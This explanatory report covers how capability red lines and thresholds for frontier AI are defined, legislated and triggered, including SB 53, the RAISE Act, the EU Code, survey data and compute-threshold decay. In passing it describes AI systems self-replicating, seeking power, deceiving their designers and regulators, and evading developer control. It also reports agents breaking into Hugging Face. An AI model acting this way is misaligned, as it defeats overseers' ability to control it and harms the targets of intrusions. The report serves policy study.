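# Designing capability red lines for frontier AI: thresholds, defensive uses and the limits of national restrictions

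## What a capability red line is and what it has to specify

A capability red line is a rule that restricts an artificial intelligence (AI) model once the model can do a specified dangerous thing, such as breaking into protected computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. The rule may restrict building, releasing or exporting the model. AI companies began publishing such rules for themselves in 2023, and regulators in the European Union and several American states have since adopted much of their structure.

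Researchers define "red line" differently. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, told their interviewees that a red line is a limit that, if crossed, should trigger a major response from developers or governments. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, used the term more strictly, for an ability that is unacceptable whatever precautions are taken. They used "capability threshold" for a level of ability that calls for adequate precautions, and noted that neither definition is universally accepted. A developer whose model reaches such a threshold can comply by adding protections, but under a strict red line it has to remove the ability or withhold the model. "Capability threshold" can also mean the level of an ability at which a duty or restriction begins, and in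 that broader sense every capability red line contains one.

### Models, weights and release

The debate is mostly about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of ability available at the time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by what models can do and sets no fixed figure for size or computing power, so the boundary moves as the technology improves. A model that counted as frontier two years ago may be ordinary now, but it can still do anything dangerous it could do then.

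A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests through an application programming interface (API), a connection between the customer's software and the developer's. The developer can then watch for misuse, filter requests and close accounts. These measures, together with training the model to refuse harmful requests, are the model's safeguards.

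An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reserves the term "open source", which people often use for such models, for releases that include more than the weights, such as the training data and training software. Open release weakens safeguards because users can run the model on their own machines, beyond the developer's filters and account checks, and can retrain it to undo its refusals. Nobody can recall weights after publication, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, whereas a developer that starts with an API can still publish the weights later.

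Many of the abilities at issue are dual use, meaning that they serve both harmful and protective or civilian purposes. A model that finds a flaw in a piece of software helps the owner repair it and an intruder exploit it, so a rule that withholds the model denies it to both.

### How a red line differs from other limits

A risk threshold limits the probability and size of a harm, whatever ability causes it. For example, a rule could forbid any model from raising the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. This is close to what legislators care about, but reliable methods for estimating that probability are lacking. Testing a model's abilities is not enough to determine it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes abilities as sources of risk, not risks in themselves, because the harm also depends on who uses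 the model and how well the targets can defend themselves. A capability red line tracks harm less accurately, but testers can check whether a model has crossed it before anyone misuses the model.

A compute threshold is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 operations to identify general-purpose models with systemic risks, and a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, placed requirements on companies that trained models with more than 10^26. Outsiders can check a model's training compute fairly easily, but it is only a proxy for what the model can do.

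A capability red line differs from a ban on particular uses because it binds the developer, usually before any user has done anything wrong. A law against breaking into computers applies to the intruder, and the EU's AI Act prohibits certain applications of AI outright. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the governments it examined mostly regulate use, while proposals in the international debate on red lines would require developers to show, before a model reaches the market, that it lacks a specified dangerous ability. One of the prohibitions in those jurisdictions concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerned the ability to carry out cyberattacks.

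### The five parts of a rule

Anyone drafting a capability red line has to settle five things: the harm to prevent, the ability that triggers the rule, the test for that ability, the consequence, and who decides. An invented rule shows how they fit together:

> No developer may release an AI model that can, without human help, take control of a company network protected by ordinary commercial defences, because such attacks could cause losses above $1 billion. A model has this ability if it succeeds in three of ten attempts on the national cybersecurity agency's practice networks, with its safeguards switched off. The agency rules on each model before release, and may license a model that crosses the line to approved defenders only.

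The harm here is a loss of more than $1 billion. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law on frontier models, similarly defines catastrophic risk by events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Stating the harm gives officials a reason for drawing the line where they do, and a basis for moving it if the ability turns out to be less closely linked to the harm than they thought.

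The trigger, the ability to take over an ordinary company network unaided, is probably the hardest part to write. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues observed that the more concrete a red line becomes, the further it drifts from the danger that motivated it. A threshold of three successes in ten attempts is easy to check, but a model might meet it with a trick that works only on the practice networks, or fail there and still be dangerous elsewhere. Existing rules are more often too vague. Jackson and colleagues give the example of "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, where uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available means. The phrase identifies a real concern but lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still listed defining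 clear, usable red lines among the research tasks for preventing loss of control over AI.

The rule specifies which practice networks the test uses, how many attempts the model gets and whether its safeguards are on. Testing with the safeguards off matters most when a developer intends to publish the weights, because anyone who downloads them can switch the safeguards off too. The Chinese developer DeepSeek adopted this condition for its open-weight candidates in December 2026, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). If customers will reach a model only through an API, a drafter could reasonably choose to test the safeguards as well.

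The consequence of crossing the line is a release limited to approved defenders. It could have been as light as a report to the government or as heavy as an order to stop development. A heavier consequence requires a more accurate test, because a false alarm is tolerable if it only means some paperwork for the developer, but not if the developer loses a product.

The hypothetical rule leaves the decision to a public agency, but in most existing schemes the developer sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges the results, sometimes with outside evaluators.

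### From the Seoul summit to law

Jackson and colleagues trace the idea of an absolute limit to the prohibitions on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, and to the oversight of biological research that could enable mass harm. The prohibitions treat some risks as intolerable instead of trying to manage them. In March 2024 a group of Western and Chinese scientists, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, applied the idea to AI in a consensus statement. They proposed lines against systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their designers and regulators about any of this. Of the five parts, the line on cyberattacks specifies a harm and a rough trigger, but not a test, a consequence or a judge.

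At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, signed voluntary commitments on severe AI risks. The text, preserved in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), committed each company to set thresholds at which such risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, to explain how it had chosen them, and to check how close its models were. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep its risks below the thresholds. Companies could define the thresholds by abilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people would use the model. They were to take advice from their home governments "as appropriate", so the final choice stayed with them. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*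 records that 27 nations at the same summit agreed to develop shared risk thresholds.

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. A few already had one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had introduced the concept in 2023, and the first such policy appeared that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025. Ten came from the original sixteen signatories, and IBM, Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu.ai were among those not on the list. Nine of the twelve contained capability thresholds, and eight set conditions for halting development. In China, DeepSeek and sixteen other companies signed a separate set of commitments in December 2024, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found strongly similar to the Seoul commitments.

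Most of these company rules require more safeguards when a model crosses the line, and a halt only if those safeguards fall short. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches "High" must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before the company deploys it, and one that reaches "Critical" must have them even during development. Google DeepMind likewise sets levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. Whether work halts therefore depends heavily on the developer's assessment of its own safeguards.

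Regulators kept this structure. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that helps companies comply with the AI Act, commits signatories to defining measurable risk tiers in terms of abilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing their thresholds for identifying potentially catastrophic abilities. The regulator does not set the level in either case. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine such schemes by a Washington research institute, attributes the resemblance to "coevolution", since many of the same companies, academics and civil society groups helped draft them on both sides of the Atlantic. California's earlier and stricter Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but the governor vetoed it in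 September 2024. None of the newer state bills that CSIS examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York revived that requirement.

### What experts wanted from thresholds

Schuett and colleagues, based at the University of Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD, surveyed experts about thresholds from mid-September to mid-October 2024, while companies were still writing their frameworks. They invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it, and 166 of the 379 took part. Academia, government, business and civil society each supplied between a fifth and about a quarter of the respondents. Nearly a third lived in the United States, and another 30% in Britain or France. Respondents rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and could skip any of them. The table gives the mean scores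 for statements that allow a comparison.

| Statement | Compute thresholds | Capability thresholds | Red lines |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| There should be thresholds of this type | 0.28 | 1.13 | 1.01 |
| They should help decide whether to pause development | not asked | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| They should help decide whether to withdraw or shut down a deployed system | not asked | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| A company that exceeds one should notify an independent public body | 0.79 | 1.16 | 1.35 |
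| A company that exceeds one should notify the government | 0.65 | 1.04 | 1.26 |

Respondents agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risks are unacceptable (1.20), and moderately supported using compute thresholds to select models for closer examination (0.68). Business respondents leaned slightly against using them this way (−0.17), while the others were clearly in favour (0.79). Business respondents also opposed separate thresholds for open-weight models (−0.42), which the others supported (0.52).

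The higher scores for red lines need careful interpretation because the survey defined a red line as an ability that is unacceptable regardless of mitigations, and someone who accepts that definition has little reason to object to a pause. The answers about capability thresholds are more informative because respondents had to consider whether safeguards would be enough. They agreed that crossing a threshold should lead to additional mitigations (1.23), but also that it remains unclear which mitigations would be adequate (1.13) and that the limitations of current tests make such thresholds hard to set and evaluate (1.21).

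Respondents had firmer views on who should set thresholds, and these views conflict with the arrangement that regulators later adopted. The statement that companies alone should set them received the lowest score in the survey (−1.43). Respondents did not want governments to set them alone either (−0.42) and preferred panels drawn from government, companies, academia, civil society and affected people (1.08). The statement with the most support was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56).

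The survey never asked whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and its report acknowledges that the questions may have implied that they are. Field and colleagues came closer to asking this in August and September 2025, when they interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere about red lines for AI that automates AI research. Opinion was divided. One participant argued that a line set too early could hold back beneficial work and that one set too late would be useless. Another expected compliance to be "a nightmare" to verify. Five clearly preferred transparency measures, such as mandatory reporting, to rigid thresholds. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to talk, and the selection was not random, so the interviews are better evidence of what the objections are than of how many experts share them.

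### Why the question became practical in 2026

In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos, a model that can reportedly find software vulnerabilities by itself. By the end of June the US government had created a voluntary scheme for examining advanced models before release. Anyone who holds back a finished model has to decide which ability justifies doing so, what evidence is enough, and who may use the model in the meantime, and a general promise to avoid intolerable risk does not answer these questions.

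Developers of open-weight models face the same decision but have less room to correct mistakes. TechNode reported that, under a policy published in December 2026, DeepSeek places each model in one of three tiers by comparing it with existing open-weight and frontier models. It does this separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek can release a model that falls below the strongest open-weight reference. A model that matches or exceeds that reference needs further analysis, mitigation and approval. In the highest tier, DeepSeek will not publish the weights without documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below its red lines.

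## Choosing the harm and how severe it must be

Developers have to look for the abilities that could cause the chosen harm, and the severity of that harm determines what level of ability crosses the red line. American states have mostly specified a short list of disasters and a minimum number of casualties or dollars in damage. The European Union covers more kinds of harm and sets no minimum figure.

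### Definitions in California, New York and the EU

Most American drafts now follow the definition in California's SB 53. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment, will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury for more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

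- gives expert-level assistance in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or commits an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes lawful activity by the federal government, information already public in a substantially similar form, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. Property can be intangible, so stolen trade secrets could count towards the billion-dollar threshold, but a fall in a company's share price does not.

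California's cyberattack route covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to attack a payment network and causes $2 billion in damage, with gang members directing each stage. The damage is twice the minimum, but the attack probably falls outside the definition because the gang oversaw it. California counts expert-level assistance to humans only where weapons are involved, so a drafter worried about criminals using AI as a tool would have to add a route for assisted cyberattacks.

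New York began with a different definition. Its legislature passed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That bill defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury for 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages, and prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's definition almost word for word. CSIS found the same figures in Illinois and Massachusetts, and two other drafts, the FRONTIER Act and a bill proposed by Anthropic, use similar ones.

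*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk without a numerical threshold. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer through the companies that build on its model.

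The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires companies that sign it to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. They must also look for other risks, drawing on examples that range from major accidents to damage to public mental health. The cyberattack category includes help that makes attacks easier for malicious people, so it would cover the gang in the example above.

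| | SB 53 and final RAISE Act | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages | No figure |
| Single incident required | Yes | No | No |
| Cyberattack directed by people with a model's help | Probably outside | Probably outside | Covered |
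| Mass manipulation | Outside | Outside | Covered |

### Single incidents and cumulative harm

SB 53 does not define "incident". The word clearly covers a self-spreading program that destroys $1.2 billion worth of data in a weekend. It does not cover 10,000 unconnected frauds of $200,000 each, even though they cost $2 billion in total. A ransomware campaign that exploits one software flaw to lock up 300 hospitals over two months may or may not qualify, depending on whether a court treats it as one incident or 300.

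New York's original bill had no single-incident requirement, so the attorney general could have tried to add up separate harms from the same model. The final act lowered the casualty threshold but required the harms to come from a single incident.

A cumulative rule catches slow or scattered harm, but it needs a time limit. Without one, it would reach almost every popular model, because a model with hundreds of millions of users will probably contribute to a billion dollars of assorted losses eventually. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note that aviation regulators set limits per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. For AI, a 12-month period would fit the way companies plan, but it could miss a biological weapons project that takes several years.

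### Foreseeable and imminent harm

California and New York require a risk to be foreseeable, but it need not be imminent. Only a separate duty to tell the authorities about an incident within 24 hours requires an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

A definition limited to imminent harm would cover very little before release, when few people outside the company have access to the model. The developer would have to know, for example, that a particular group was about to use the model to spread a pathogen. A foreseeable-risk rule covers a model that could give such a group expert help, even if nobody has identified the group. A broad reading of that rule could cover almost any capable model, because almost any misuse is foreseeable. The word "material" is supposed to prevent this, but neither state attaches a probability to it.

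The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act counted harm that other people inflict using a model only if it met three conditions. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct had to be foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented that conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *California's SB 53*, called this a narrower standard than California's. How much narrower depends on whether a court considers the probability of misuse by one user or across all users. If one user in ten million would attempt a mass attack, any particular user is very unlikely to do so, but a model with 100 million users would have about ten who would.

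### Total and marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer to limit marginal risk where the danger already exists, as with cyberattacks. Where AI creates the danger, as when a system escapes human control, there is no earlier risk to subtract. They also want the increase stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

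If the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack is already above a limit on total risk, the rule blocks even a model that adds nothing to it. A marginal limit, which caps the risk each model adds, allows small additions to accumulate. If each model may raise that chance by half a percentage point, five developers whose models each add 0.4 points all comply, but together they raise it by two points.

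A marginal rule also needs a baseline, and it is not obvious whether the baseline should include AI models already in use. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies may also count models they expect competitors to release, each could use the others' recklessness to justify its own.

SB 53 partly addresses this problem by letting a developer disregard the risk from information that is available in a "substantially similar form" from a source such as a library or website. Information that is available only from another foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose model, does not qualify. "Substantially similar form" could be read widely enough to exclude any laboratory procedure whose parts are scattered across published articles, or narrowly enough that the exclusion does not apply when a model assembles those parts into a working plan and corrects the user's mistakes.

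The EU's Code also takes into account what a model adds, such as whether it significantly lowers the barriers to entry for malicious actors, but it allows comparison with existing AI models. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe" if it scores no higher than a reference model on relevant tests and no known difference would materially increase the risk. According to CSIS, the developer can then avoid the Code's requirement for outside evaluation. The reference model must have passed a full risk assessment or been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, which makes it harder for risk to rise gradually as each new model is compared with the last.

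### How high to set the floor

A high severity floor limits officials' discretion. California's vetoed SB 1047 included "grave harm to public safety and security" among its catastrophic outcomes, as CSIS notes. A government that disliked a company, or the political answers its model gave, could interpret such a phrase very broadly. It would be much harder to apply a threshold of 50 deaths to an embarrassing answer. A high floor also concentrates testing on a few dangers. Koessler and colleagues think limits on developers may be especially justified where a single event could cause large-scale harm and no downstream company could be held responsible.

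The objection that high floors come too late fits the reporting rules better than the definition of catastrophic risk, which covers harm that has not yet happened. In both California and New York, the theft of a model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, or in a catastrophe as the law defines it. If a thief took a model capable of helping with a biological weapon, the developer would have no duty under these provisions to report the theft until someone was hurt. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have required a report if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm.

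High floors also leave out serious harms. A cyberattack on a hospital network that kills 40 people and costs $600 million is below both of California's figures. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) recommends thresholds in eight areas, including discrimination and socioeconomic disruption, which seldom result from one identifiable incident. It also recommends setting thresholds with a margin of safety, so that a developer has to act before the danger point.

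A drafter can address much of this by setting two severity thresholds, a low one for reporting duties and a high one for orders to withhold a model. The EU already requires developers to report even a single death as a "serious incident", a much lower threshold than the American definitions of catastrophe.

### From a tolerable risk to a level of ability

These American laws all specify how severe a catastrophe must be, but not how probable it may become before the risk is unacceptable. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies, and eventually regulators, should first decide what probability of a given harm to accept, then use that limit to help set capability thresholds. They would build a risk model, which maps the routes from an AI system's abilities to the harm, and use it to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards.

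This could correct a bias in existing thresholds. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to a catastrophe, without considering how likely that was. This omission can make a threshold too strict. Using the same scale for different harms would also keep a drafter from accidentally tolerating far more risk from hacking than from biological weapons.

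The following calculation is illustrative, and its figures are invented. Suppose people make 200 serious attempts a year to cause a certain kind of catastrophe, and a regulator will tolerate one additional catastrophe per thousand years, or 0.001 per year. If the number of attempts stays the same, the limit for each attempt is:

> 0.001 ÷ 200 = 0.000005, or 0.0005 percentage points

The model may therefore turn at most one more attempt in 200,000 into a success. No trial could measure a change that small. Even if nobody succeeded without the model, testers would need about 600,000 realistic, model-assisted attempts, all of them failures, to be 95% confident that the success rate was below the limit. If some people succeeded without the model, the trial would usually have to be far larger, because testers would have to distinguish between two tiny rates.

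The limit also depends heavily on the assumptions. It would be ten times as high with 20 attempts a year instead of 200. The model might also lead more people to try. If each attempt has a one in 50,000 chance of succeeding, 50 extra attempts a year would use up the whole allowance, even if the model made no one more skilled.

Other industries have no agreed figure for tolerable risk either. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Even the most lenient figure would make the allowance in the example a thousand times smaller.

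An obvious objection to the method is that the probabilities are guesses, and Koessler and colleagues concede much of this. There have been few incidents to learn from, so estimates depend largely on modelling and expert judgement. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know more about their models, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. A company that wants to release a model can exploit the uncertainty to produce a low estimate.

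As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues discuss dividing a biological attack into stages, from the initial idea to the release of the weapon, and having different people estimate each one. This makes the result harder to rig, but errors can still multiply. If five assessors each put the chance of passing their stage at twice its true value, the combined estimate is 32 times the true value. Koessler and colleagues conclude that, for now, risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds but not determine them.

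Two years later, Jackson and colleagues still found no consensus on the best method. The techniques used for nuclear power stations assume that engineers can identify most of the ways a system might fail, which is unrealistic for a general-purpose model. Jackson and colleagues compared two proposals. One estimates risk through detailed scenarios, and the other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that analysts update as test results and incidents come in. A network can show how the later stages of a cyberattack depend on the earlier ones, but experts have trouble supplying well-calibrated probabilities for it.

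Without a reliable number, regulators describe abilities instead, as California does with "expert-level assistance". The calculation is still useful for checking a description, because a drafter can write down how many people might seek that assistance, how often they would succeed with it and the resulting yearly risk. Critics can then dispute each figure separately.

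## Choosing the trigger and keeping it current

Most AI models are far too weak to cause a catastrophe, so a law that made every developer test every model would waste much effort. Laws on frontier models usually impose duties only above a certain figure for something easier to establish than capability, such as the computing power used in training or the developer's revenue. In a capability red line, that figure determines which developers have to run tests, and the test results determine which models the rule restricts. If legislators choose the figure badly, a dangerous model may never be tested.

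| Trigger | When the answer is available | Who can check it | Ways around it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly, before training | Anyone with the developer's or cloud provider's records | Leaving some computation out of the count | Efficient models; gains from longer computation during use |
| Parameter count | Before training | Anyone, if the weights are public; otherwise the developer | Running many small models together | Small models with better training |
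| Developer's spending or revenue | From budgets, or at the end of the year | Auditors | Splitting the business into several companies | Dangerous models from small developers |
| Rank among current models | After training, and it changes as rivals release models | Anyone who can run the same tests on all the models | Keeping the strongest model out of the comparison | Older models that are still dangerous |
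| Tested ability | During or after training | Evaluators with enough access | Testing weakly, or not at all | Abilities that testers fail to bring out |

### Compute and size

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act use 10^26, as did the vetoed SB 1047 and the rescinded executive order of 2023. The order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

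These figures are rough proxies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no research had found models trained with more than 10^26 operations especially likely to be catastrophic. SB 1047's supporters mostly meant the figure to capture the generation after GPT-4. However, OpenAI's next big advance, o1, came in September 2024 from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and its training almost certainly fell below the threshold. Both models also did better when they had more time to work on an answer, but a threshold based on training compute does not count computation during use.

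It is also unclear which computation to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computation used to produce artificial training data, or training runs that fail and have to restart. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on training and another 3 × 10^25 on generating the training data. The model is over California's threshold only if the second figure counts. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which settles part of the question. The harder cases are a model that never stops learning and one that needed little computation because an earlier AI system designed it.

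Parameter count, the number of weights in a model, is a weaker proxy because it does not reflect how long the model trained or on what data. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite Microsoft research that put o1-mini at about 100 billion parameters and an early version of o1 at about 300 billion, though they caution that the figures may be wrong. They also doubt that hundreds of small models working in parallel are safer than one large model. The EU AI Act lists parameter count as one of several criteria the Commission can use to designate a model, and it probably should not count for more than that.

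### Why a fixed compute figure decays

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If a certain ability takes C₀ operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years it takes:

> C = C₀ ÷ g^t

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates algorithmic progress at about sixfold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) relies on an earlier estimate of threefold. Some figures discussed on the forum LessWrong are much higher. One post is titled *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, and some of the data discussed there imply that the cost of reaching a given test score fell 16- to 26-fold a year. One participant thought the method overestimated progress but that threefold was too low, partly because estimates based only on the first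 stage of training leave out improvements from later stages.

The table applies three of these rates to an ability that initially takes 10^26 operations.

| Yearly improvement | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10 months |

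The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. At the sixfold rate, a developer could have matched it in December 2026 with about 4 × 10^24 operations, below both the EU's and California's thresholds.

Training runs are also getting larger, so a fixed compute threshold catches more models over time. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Many of them will be well behind the frontier by then. SB 1047's drafters tried to limit this growth by adding a second condition, that the computation cost at least $100 million. But a cost threshold becomes outdated even faster than a compute threshold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that the computation a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold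 a year. Combined with a sixfold annual gain in efficiency, this would reduce the cost of training a $100 million capability to about $13 million after one year and $1.6 million after two.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish announced that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, and some had used far fewer operations. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they release a new model above 10^26, so a model below that threshold would not trigger the requirement, however capable it was. McCandlish added that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for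 sharing AI models.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an earlier sign of the problem. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reported that Anthropic told him the model was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, though the company then expected future models to be much bigger. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause.

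Anthropic now recommends a lower threshold. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. At the sixfold rate, moving from 10^26 to 10^25 offsets about 15 months of progress. Anthropic concedes in the framework that a threshold based on abilities may eventually be necessary.

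### Compute as a first screen

The main reason to keep compute as a trigger is that it is known early. A developer has to reserve chips before a large training run, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use before there is a model to test. With a few months' notice, a regulator can arrange access and prepare tests. The test results then determine whether the model crosses the red line.

Much of the criticism of compute thresholds is weaker if the threshold only selects models for testing. Testing a harmless model adds only the expense of the test, whereas a dangerous model below the threshold escapes the rule, so the threshold should be low, probably well below 10^26. Even a low threshold will miss some small models made by distillation, which means training them on a large model's outputs. Distillation can give a small model much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the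 computation. The RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 covered some distilled models for this reason.

OpenAI has proposed a different early measure, pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on this loss. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss reflects efficiency gains that a count of operations leaves out. However, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that pretraining loss is unaffected by reinforcement learning, which comes later.

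Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, illustrated this with the company's internal index of general ability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, so a limit based on loss would have stopped it first, even though it scored 137 and o3 scored 149. These figures come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post. Kaplan also warned that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. A limit on the first stage alone could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour.

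The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss varies with the training data and with how a model divides text into pieces. To compare losses between companies, a regulator would have to fix a common text and a common way of scoring it.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of these measurement problems by applying frontier regulation to large developers. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development for general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Spending is easier to audit than training compute, and the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the list of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten such firms in the United States in 2025.

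Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument also concerns what a law should regulate. A thief who steals an unusually efficient training method could build a dangerous model elsewhere, even if every model the original developer has released is safe. An employee could sabotage the systems a company uses to test its models. Two models might be dangerous only in combination, for example if one can act independently and the other knows how to make a pathogen. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, whose products can become risky overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the firm. By contrast, a pill that has left the factory does not normally become more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does next.

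Regulating the company also makes it less important to decide when an altered model counts as a new one. Developers constantly retrain models, combine them and connect them to other software. A covered company could instead report regularly on any dangerous abilities it has found, and separately before any decision likely to increase them substantially.

A company might try to divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with this as they do in banking and employment law, by treating companies under common control as one. A law limited to the largest companies would be inadequate if small developers' models, well behind the frontier, could help many people make biological weapons, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this problem. They recommend large investments in protecting critical infrastructure,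 and argue that the leading developers would still need special oversight.

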